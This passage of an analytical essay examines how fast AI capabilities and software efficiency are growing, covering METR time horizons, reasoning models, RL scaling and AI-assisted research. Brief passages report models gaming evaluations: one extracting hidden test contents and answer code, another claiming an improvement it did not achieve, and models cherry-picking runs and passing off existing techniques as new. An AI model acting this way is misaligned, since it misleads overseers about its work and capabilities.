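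Nanochat, the cheap model that matches GPT-2, offers a partial check on these estimates. Its software gain was about 100× over seven years, or about 1.9× a year. That is much closer to the 1.68× a year that Amodei's team estimated in 2020 than to the newer estimate of 4×. Over seven years, a rate of 1.68× would have given a gain of 38×, and 4× would have given 16,000×.

Byrnes divided the 100× among learning algorithms, engineering and data by choosing numbers that fit the total, so the split illustrates his account but doesn't test it. The large share he gives to data is plausible because nanochat learned from carefully selected educational material, whereas GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The comparison uses tests of reasoning and knowledge, which suit nanochat's training text.

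The nanochat comparison also covers only one low level of capability. If the most important methods help more at larger scale, a cheap copy of GPT-2 will miss much of their benefit. The comparison is good evidence against 4× a year for small models since 2019, but it can't rule out that rate for the largest models in 2025, which Amodei was describing.

### An experiment that would narrow the range

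Companies have begun to publish more data. In November 2026 OpenAI released the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

A chart of loss against date can't show whether software or compute caused the change. One explanation, from a commenter known as gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up its main stage of training for two years, then combined the research accumulated in that time with several increases in compute. If so, both inputs jumped at about the same time, which is when their effects are hardest for any statistical method to separate.

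Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Even a loss curve with compute figures would therefore cover only part of software progress.

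Experiments could separate the effects of compute and algorithms because the researcher would set each model's budget, rather than the laboratory's business plan. For this reason, Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also concludes that targeted experiments are the best way forward. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency estimates at several scales as the ideal new data.

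A useful experiment would train models with the standard methods of 2020, 2023 and 2026, using 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP for each method. Repeating this with 2020's training text and with 2026's would take 18 runs, each measured on both loss and benchmark scores. If the gap between old and new methods were the same at every budget, software would be a separate multiplier, as it is in the simple identity. If the gap widened as budgets grew, the methods would be scale-dependent. If the 2020 method almost matched the newer ones when trained on 2026's text, Millidge would be right about data.

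At the price implied by the $1.2 billion estimate for Grok 4, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.4 million, and all 18 would cost about $16 million. Tuning each method fairly at each size would raise the total, perhaps several times over. The largest run would use 1/500 of Grok 4's compute, but far more than the runs of Gundlach and colleagues, whose Transformers used less than 10^18 FLOP. The later stages of training would need a separate experiment.

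AI companies may already have much of this information. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare new methods with recent ones every few months. Training budgets grow little in that time, so scale dependence would hardly inflate the rate of software progress they measure. Their internal figures would then be better evidence than a comparison between today's models and an LSTM, and Davidson has asked them to publish the data.

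## Did reasoning models start a new S-curve?

The arrival of reasoning models is the best recent test of the three positions, because several groups were already tracking language model capabilities when the method changed. OpenAI released the first commercial reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. If they started a new S-curve, progress should have sped up around then and should slow as the method nears its ceiling. If they mainly gave companies something new to spend money on, progress should slow when the extra spending slows.

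### What changed in late 2024

Until then, training a language model consisted mostly of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, followed by instruction tuning. For a reasoning model, developers add a large stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding exercises. The model writes a long chain of thought before each answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model also writes long chains of thought when answering users, so it uses far more computation per answer than an ordinary language model.

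Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the extra training behind reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times the pretraining compute. That is a big one-time gain from a single method, but it equals only about ten months of ordinary progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from more training compute and threefold from better software.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o1-mini scores 136.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest ordinary models of mid-2024, scores 130. The index had been rising by about 8 points a year, so this gap was also worth about ten months of progress. The agreement is partly luck, since the 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138 and Claude had already been out for almost three months when o1-mini was released. The gain was far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required to call a jump in other technologies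 a discontinuity.

### How much faster progress became

Reasoning models seem to have changed the slope of the trend more than its level. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024. The ECI speed-up began five months before o1-preview was released. The April date could easily be several months off because it was fitted to a handful of record-setting models, but if it is right, something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

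Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test, which fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The team fitted them to early data and scored them on how well they predicted the next six months. On three of these measures (ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of any exact rate.

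A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on. The team also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Still, the three measures that sped up all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

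The gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones has kept growing. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The 6-point figure probably understates what pretraining could still achieve, because developers have since turned most of their best base models (models that have only been pretrained) into reasoning models.

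METR's doubling times depend on which models and tasks it includes. The January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, gave these results:

| Models released since | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Yearly growth, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The difference between the two suites comes from the changed tasks rather than from progress, since the models are mostly the same. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. Doubling times shorten from row to row in both suites, which is better evidence of a speed-up. METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6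 months, or tenfold growth a year.

### Long tasks and tasks that need judgement

By 2026 METR was struggling to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's test suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because the model could do most of the hardest tasks, the suite could barely establish an upper limit on its ability.

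Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model used an intermediate submission to learn what the hidden tests contained, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes an automatic check, so the method behind the faster trend may also make the trend harder to measure.

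The November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. It is not yet clear whether this improvement is a slower version of the same exponential, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

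Naam extrapolates from ECI that the best model on 1 September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes for work its employees assign. The difference in growth rates matters more here than the size of the gap, and Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The reasoning S-curve may therefore have been steep mainly for work that a program can grade.

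### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the recent speed-up could be temporary. They looked for signs of levelling off in METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

They first fitted one logistic curve to the horizons. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes stops accelerating, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point. The models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes.

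METR had found an inflection point far in the future, and the two results differ partly because they measure errors on different scales. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives the newest models most of the weight. On that scale, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon counts ten times as much as an estimate that doubles GPT-4's 5-minute horizon. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. The single logistic missed by about 5 minutes on average and METR's exponential by about 18, but Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because the curves were fitted to different targets.

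Their main proposal has two parts. A model's time horizon h depends on the quality of its base model, b, and of its reasoning, r:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The base part b and the reasoning part r both follow logistic curves over time, and r is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. The formula multiplies the parts because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes a strong base model much more useful. When fitted to METR's data, the base curve reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026.

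Their interpretation is close to the succession view. In their account, base models improved exponentially until more data and larger models became too expensive, then reasoning took over, and progress will level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. They also tried exponential and flexible curves for b and r. The typical error was 14 minutes with logistic curves, 23 with flexible curves and 54 with exponentials. These errors were measured on the data used for fitting, so they are weak evidence of how well each version forecasts.

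### Why a fixed list of S-curves has to slow down

Part of their argument is pure mathematics and does not depend on METR's data. Suppose capability is the product of several logistic curves. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the growth rates of the components add up:

growth rate = r₁(1 − s₁) + r₂(1 − s₂) + … + rₙ(1 − sₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the steepnesses, and each s is the fraction of its ceiling that a component has reached. Each s can only rise, so each term and the total can only shrink. For example, three components with a steepness of 1 and midpoints far apart give a growth rate of about 3 at first, 2 once one has levelled off, 1 once two have, and 0 once all three have.

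Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for evenly spaced curves. In their formula, the growth rate falls steadily through the middle period, although they describe that period as continued exponential growth. With k curves at intervals of α, the rate at time x is about k − x/α. On a logarithmic chart, the slowdown therefore begins around the first midpoint, long before the last curve saturates. Growth can keep its pace only if new curves keep being added, just as the replacement model needs new devices to keep arriving.

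But METR's trend sped up, which a pure product of logistic curves can never do. Ge and colleagues' fitted formula can speed up because of the "1 +" in it. While r is tiny, the bracket is almost 1 and reasoning adds almost nothing. Once γ₂ × r is large, reasoning contributes its full growth rate, until the reasoning curve nears its own ceiling and stops contributing. The table below uses invented figures. The base curve has a steepness of 1 and its midpoint in year 0, the reasoning curve has a steepness of 2 and its midpoint in year 4, and γ₂ is 100.

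| Year | Growth rate from base | Growth rate from reasoning | Total | As yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.4× |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1.8× |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 4.0× |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 5.3× |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.3× |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0× |

Growth is fastest in year 3 and has almost stopped by year 6. Someone with data only up to year 3 would see progress accelerating and have no obvious reason to expect it to stop.

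### Why the ceiling stays hidden

Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost the same as

y ≈ K × e^(−r·t₀) × e^(rt).

The ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ affect the early part of the curve only through the product K × e^(−r·t₀). If K is 1,000 times larger and t₀ is later by ln(1,000)/r, the early curve does not change. At one doubling every 131 days, that delay is 3.6 years. A curve that reaches half of a 10-hour ceiling today therefore fits the same early measurements as one that reaches half of a 10,000-hour ceiling in 3.6 years.

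A logistic curve separates clearly from the exponential it started on only as it nears its midpoint. It is 11% below the exponential three doubling times before the midpoint, 33% below one doubling time before, and 50% below at the midpoint. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so even a 50% shortfall would be barely visible in one model's result. Two doubling times after the midpoint, the logistic is at a fifth of the exponential, an obvious gap. At METR's recent rate, forecasters would recognise the ceiling about nine months after the midpoint.

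Ge and colleagues thought they already had data from beyond the midpoint, but only three of their 15 models came out after June 2025.

### What happened next

The single logistic curve failed about two weeks after the paper appeared, when METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. Even the bottom of that model's interval, 5.3 hours (about 320 minutes), was far above the curve's ceiling. METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, well above 200 minutes, but that model was not among the 15 and its interval reached down to 110 minutes.

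People who extended the exponential also underestimated progress. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge. It stays close to METR's long-run trend until about 3 July 2026, so Opus 4.6 was about as far from one forecast as from the other. After that the two-part model levels off, but by then METR's old suite could not have shown the difference because its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

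ECI has no such limit. It rose 13.4 points in the 11 months between o1-mini and GPT-5, and another 16 in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, a rate of 14.8 points a year in both periods. METR's November update also found horizons still growing exponentially on tasks a program can check. The evidence up to late 2026 therefore counts against a plateau that began in the summer, though a few months is a short time to detect one.

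Ge and colleagues did not commit to a plateau. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They were right about the fragility, since the exponential forecasts missed too. Their own model is also fragile, in a way they mention only briefly. If growth continues, someone can always add a third S-curve, so continued growth can refute a particular set of midpoints but not the general theory.

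The model's account of base models has held up less well. It says they passed the midpoint of their S-curve in November 2024 because scaling had become too expensive. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham showed that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. If gw is right that OpenAI had failed to scale up for two years, and that a base model codenamed Spud then incorporated the accumulated research all at once, the apparent ceiling was a delay at one company.

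Overall capability did not speed up along with the base models. OpenAI's loss data breaks from its trend, but ECI and METR's own capability index, MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR published this hypothesis on 5 December in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

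Ge and colleagues' formula treats h as the product of a base-model factor, b, and a reasoning factor. If that is right, and h is growing at its old speed while b grows faster, the reasoning factor must be growing more slowly. They predicted such a slowdown for mid-2026, but they did not expect base models to recover and offset it. The inference that reasoning has slowed is weak, though, because nobody knows how much capability a given fall in loss on OpenAI's code should bring.

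### Was it a new method or new spending?

People who credit spending can accept every number above and explain it differently. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began producing reasoning tokens, and companies let them use more compute per answer. Scaling up reinforcement learning or compute per answer costs more money.

Spending on reinforcement learning could also grow unusually fast at first, because even the $1 million that Amodei mentioned was a small part of a leading model's training budget in 2024. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a laboratory's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, it catches up with the rest of training in a year. After that it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.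 Because of this limit, some forecasters who accepted that time horizons were growing tenfold a year expected the rate to fall back in 2026 or 2027.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks from AI, tried to work out what that money buys. Ord's main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1. Both plot accuracy on a mathematics competition against the logarithm of compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference (the computation a model does while answering). Accuracy rose steadily on both, but about half as steeply for reinforcement learning. An improvement that takes 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

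Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier studies had found that 1,000 times more inference improved performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. To get the same step from reinforcement learning alone, a company would have to scale it up a millionfold. That was conceivable when reinforcement learning cost almost nothing, but a lab that already spends as much on it as on pretraining cannot do it. Ord concluded that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over.

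Companies can still scale up inference, but they pay for it with every answer, whereas they pay for training only once. If longer chains of thought raise the cost of an answer from 1 cent to $1, the extra cost is $990,000 for a million answers and $990 million for a billion, which is as much as a very large training run. A user with one valuable problem may gladly pay for the longer reasoning, but a company with a billion users cannot provide it to all of them.

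Ord's slopes come from one early model and one mathematics test, and a better training method could change them. His forecast has also not come true so far. If reinforcement learning stopped being cheap around mid-2025, ECI should have risen more slowly afterwards, but it kept rising at 14.8 points a year.

Spending much more on reinforcement learning made progress moderately faster but did not produce a leap either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting 8-hour horizons by August 2025, as developers poured compute into reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours, though the doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025. Progress has not yet slowed, even though developers have run out of cheap increases in this spending. Something else has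 probably contributed since 2025, possibly better base models, better training methods or help from AI itself.

The view that methods produce gains only at scale also explains part of this. People had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022, and reinforcement learning is decades older. Neither produced anything like o1 until base models could solve enough hard problems to give reinforcement learning successes to reward. On this view, the money spent on pretraining before 2024 made the new method possible, and larger base models should make further reinforcement learning more productive.

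### One speed-up or two?

Anthropic's progress sped up later than OpenAI's, which may show whether the gain from reasoning models is running out. A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread of comments on language models, splits the ECI record by company. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. The leading edge of the industry never sped up fourfold, because each company doubled its pace once, at a different time. The blogger asks why Anthropic's speedup should not simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year late.

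METR instead thought AI itself had probably driven much of Anthropic's recent benchmark gain by doing research at the company, but it cited no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The article also reports that scores on AECI, a benchmark index for Anthropic's models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's wider estimate was that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

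Outsiders can't check that last finding, the one that matters most here. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning, its pace should settle at the new rate and eventually slow as the method matures. If research done by AI models caused the speed-up, its pace should keep rising as the models improve, and other companies should see a second speed-up as their own models take on more of the research. OpenAI's faster pretraining gains since February 2026 could be an early sign of that second speed-up or, if gw is right, just the end of a long delay.

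### What would settle it

A company could separate these explanations by varying independently the inputs that changed together. It would apply the same reinforcement learning to three of its base models, say from 2024, 2025 and 2026, using 1%, 10% and 100% of the compute used for pretraining. It would then test all nine resulting models at several fixed limits on output tokens, on both tasks a program can grade and tasks that experts have to judge.

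If the reasoning method is near its ceiling, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning should add less than the one before, on any base model. If Ord is right, each tenfold increase should add about the same small amount, and cost will end the trend before any technical limit does. If the method depends on scale, the 2026 base model should gain more than the 2024 one from the same relative budget. If longer chains of thought produced most of the improvement, the nine models' scores should be much closer together when the models are limited to short answers.

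Outsiders such as METR and Epoch AI could already do the last part by testing each new model at the same few token limits as the previous one and reporting how much of each gain remains at the lowest limit. To do the rest, they would need to know how much compute each company uses for reinforcement learning.

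## Would new methods keep coming if spending slowed?

Spending on AI has grown throughout the period for which researchers have good records, so nobody has seen how software progresses without that growth. If spending slowed and researchers kept finding better methods at the old rate, the succession view would gain a lot of support. If discoveries slowed along with budgets, then new methods depend on spending too, and the two explanations would largely become one.

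### A formula for producing ideas

Economists describe this relationship with an idea-production function. Cunningham and colleagues apply one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is software efficiency, then

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ,

where R is research effort, λ sets how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and φ describes how past ideas affect new ones. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make the next ones easier. A negative φ means that researchers have already taken the easy ideas.

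Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R^λ × A^(φ−1). With φ below 1, this rate falls as A rises unless research effort grows too. It stays constant when

growth of A = λ / (1 − φ) × growth of R.

Cunningham and colleagues put both growth rates at about 3× a year, which makes the ratio λ/(1 − φ) about 1. One combination that fits is λ = 1 and φ = 0. With those values, if research effort stayed constant, new methods would keep coming, but software efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year instead of exponentially. After five years, software would be about 6.5 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 243 times at the old rate.

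Research effort need not mean money for chips, however. It combines researchers, L, with the compute they use for experiments, E. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R = L^0.55 × E^0.45

A compute bottleneck is a situation in which extra researchers add little because they have no spare compute for testing their ideas. Greenblatt's formula has only a mild one. A more general formula allows for stronger ones:

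R = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This becomes Greenblatt's formula as ρ approaches 0, and the bottleneck tightens as ρ becomes more negative. The table shows research effort relative to a starting level of 1.

| Bottleneck | 10× the researchers, same compute | 100× the researchers, same compute | Same researchers, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 12.6 | 0.35 |
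| Strong (ρ = −1) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Complete (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If compute is a strong bottleneck, research effort cannot rise above 2.2 without more compute, however many researchers a company hires or replaces with AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute from changes in the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive.

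### What inventions cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, collected 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute behind the experiments in the original paper. Some examples:

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
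|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed no full training run. Among the rest, compute per innovation rose about 2.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 3.4×. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation roughly doubled each year.

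Researchers with more chips tend to use them, so higher compute use does not prove that new methods need more compute. Barnett asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, which was already small by 2020 standards, would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. These figures probably overstate the effect of a cap, since researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

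The Transformer is in the half of methods that would have survived the GPT-2 cap. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, and in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues it accounted for most of the measured software gain by 2023. Chinchilla's result, the next largest gain, would have far exceeded the cap. The most valuable method was cheap to find, and most of the money went into using it at scale. This fits the view that new methods help only when scaled up, but it is hard to generalise from one invention.

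Barnett's totals also understate the resources the research used. They count only published experiments, leaving out failed ideas, early attempts and the earlier work that each invention built on. Many of the original papers did not test their ideas on large models, so the totals also miss the large-scale tests that others ran later.

Companies' budgets suggest that developing new methods takes a lot of compute. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to the final training runs of its models, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. A company that wants the most progress for its money would keep buying experiment compute until another dollar spent on it helped no more than another dollar spent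 on staff. The high spending therefore suggests that companies think compute limits their research, although they could be wrong.

Some ideas, such as filtering out poor training text, need a large test because they look better on small models than on large ones. Others look worse on small models, so researchers who ran only a small test would wrongly reject them. According to Josephson, Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that software progress has not slowed even though the number of frontier-sized runs has fallen. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, more than most outside researchers can get.

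### DeepSeek and the chip limits

DeepSeek is the usual example of progress with relatively little compute. American export controls restricted its access to the best chips, yet its V3 model was close to the frontier when it came out at the end of 2024. The final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many. Josephson attributes the difference to mixture-of-experts design, multi-head latent attention and low-precision arithmetic.

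DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a chip shortage pushes engineers to use chips better, but weaker evidence that new ideas don't need compute. DeepSeek's published experiments on multi-head latent attention alone used about half the compute of GPT-3's training run. Barnett also found that DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for V3. The other 12 came from elsewhere, often from companies with far more chips. So DeepSeek shows how well one company can do on a tight budget while the rest of the industry keeps spending. If every company slowed its spending at once, there would be fewer ideas to borrow.

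### Can AI supply the ideas?

Companies could also make up for some of the lost funding by having AI models do research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time. The models had to invent a post-training technique that matched a recent one by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model could have seen the human paper, because it was too recent and they had no internet access.

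GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The figure was 35% on a more generous measure, but Sol's method also slowed training. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the best results, which makes a useless method look better by luck, and their write-ups presented existing techniques as new. A person would have to check everything, which would take up some of the labour the models were meant to save.

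Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial reconstruction of the published method. So the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one. This was a single task, so it can't show how often AI invents useful methods, and Owen and Bye expect later models to do much better.

Agents have shown the same weakness in other tests. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents without internet access and found no fundamentally new method in any run, because the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. METR tested agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each 1% of speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains almost stopped after a few thousand dollars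 of spending.

The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Anthropic described Claude as able to do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. If that is right, AI research could extend the gains from current methods for a long time without producing another such shift.

### Is AI already speeding up research at Anthropic?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence from inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

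METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older models scored below their true ability or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

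*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress.

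Tadepalli objects that AI assistance and experiment compute probably grew together. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour, but if experiment compute rises in step with labour, doubling both is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, and part of that could come from hiring people, so Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half.

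Ruling out training compute doesn't answer this objection, because experiments use a separate and much larger part of the budget. The two estimates also imply different results if Anthropic stopped buying more experiment compute. If AI labour accounts for most of the extra speed and compute is only a mild bottleneck, most of that speed should remain. If Tadepalli is right, much of it would disappear. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the public report, so outsiders can't easily choose between the two estimates.

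Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strongly better models would have to boost research for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With a research return of 1, each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025, so productivity rose about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains and faster engineers are only one part of research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself.

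If the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is too weak to sustain itself, it can slow the decline in progress after spending stops growing but cannot prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to keep strengthening as models improve, so a spending slowdown in 2028 could have a much smaller effect than one in 2026.

### Is research becoming too narrow?

The idea-production function treats past knowledge as a stock that only grows. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, they argue that a successful method can also use up the variety that the next one would need.

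A Gini coefficient, calculated for each year from the ten most distinctive keywords in each paper's abstract, measures how narrow research had become. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords dominate. It stayed at about 0.26 through the rise of the web and the deep-learning boom of 2012, then rose to 0.33 in the eight years after the Transformer appeared. Of 919,000 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% were into AI.

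They also counted ideas, treating each noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. The number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough and then fell below it. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. A decline may also have begun since large language models arrived, but Lu and colleagues think it is too early to be sure.

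If this is right, money may have delayed the next method by drawing researchers to the same topic, even while it improved the current one. A spending slowdown might then send some of them back to neglected ideas, as could have happened if language researchers had gone on improving LSTMs.

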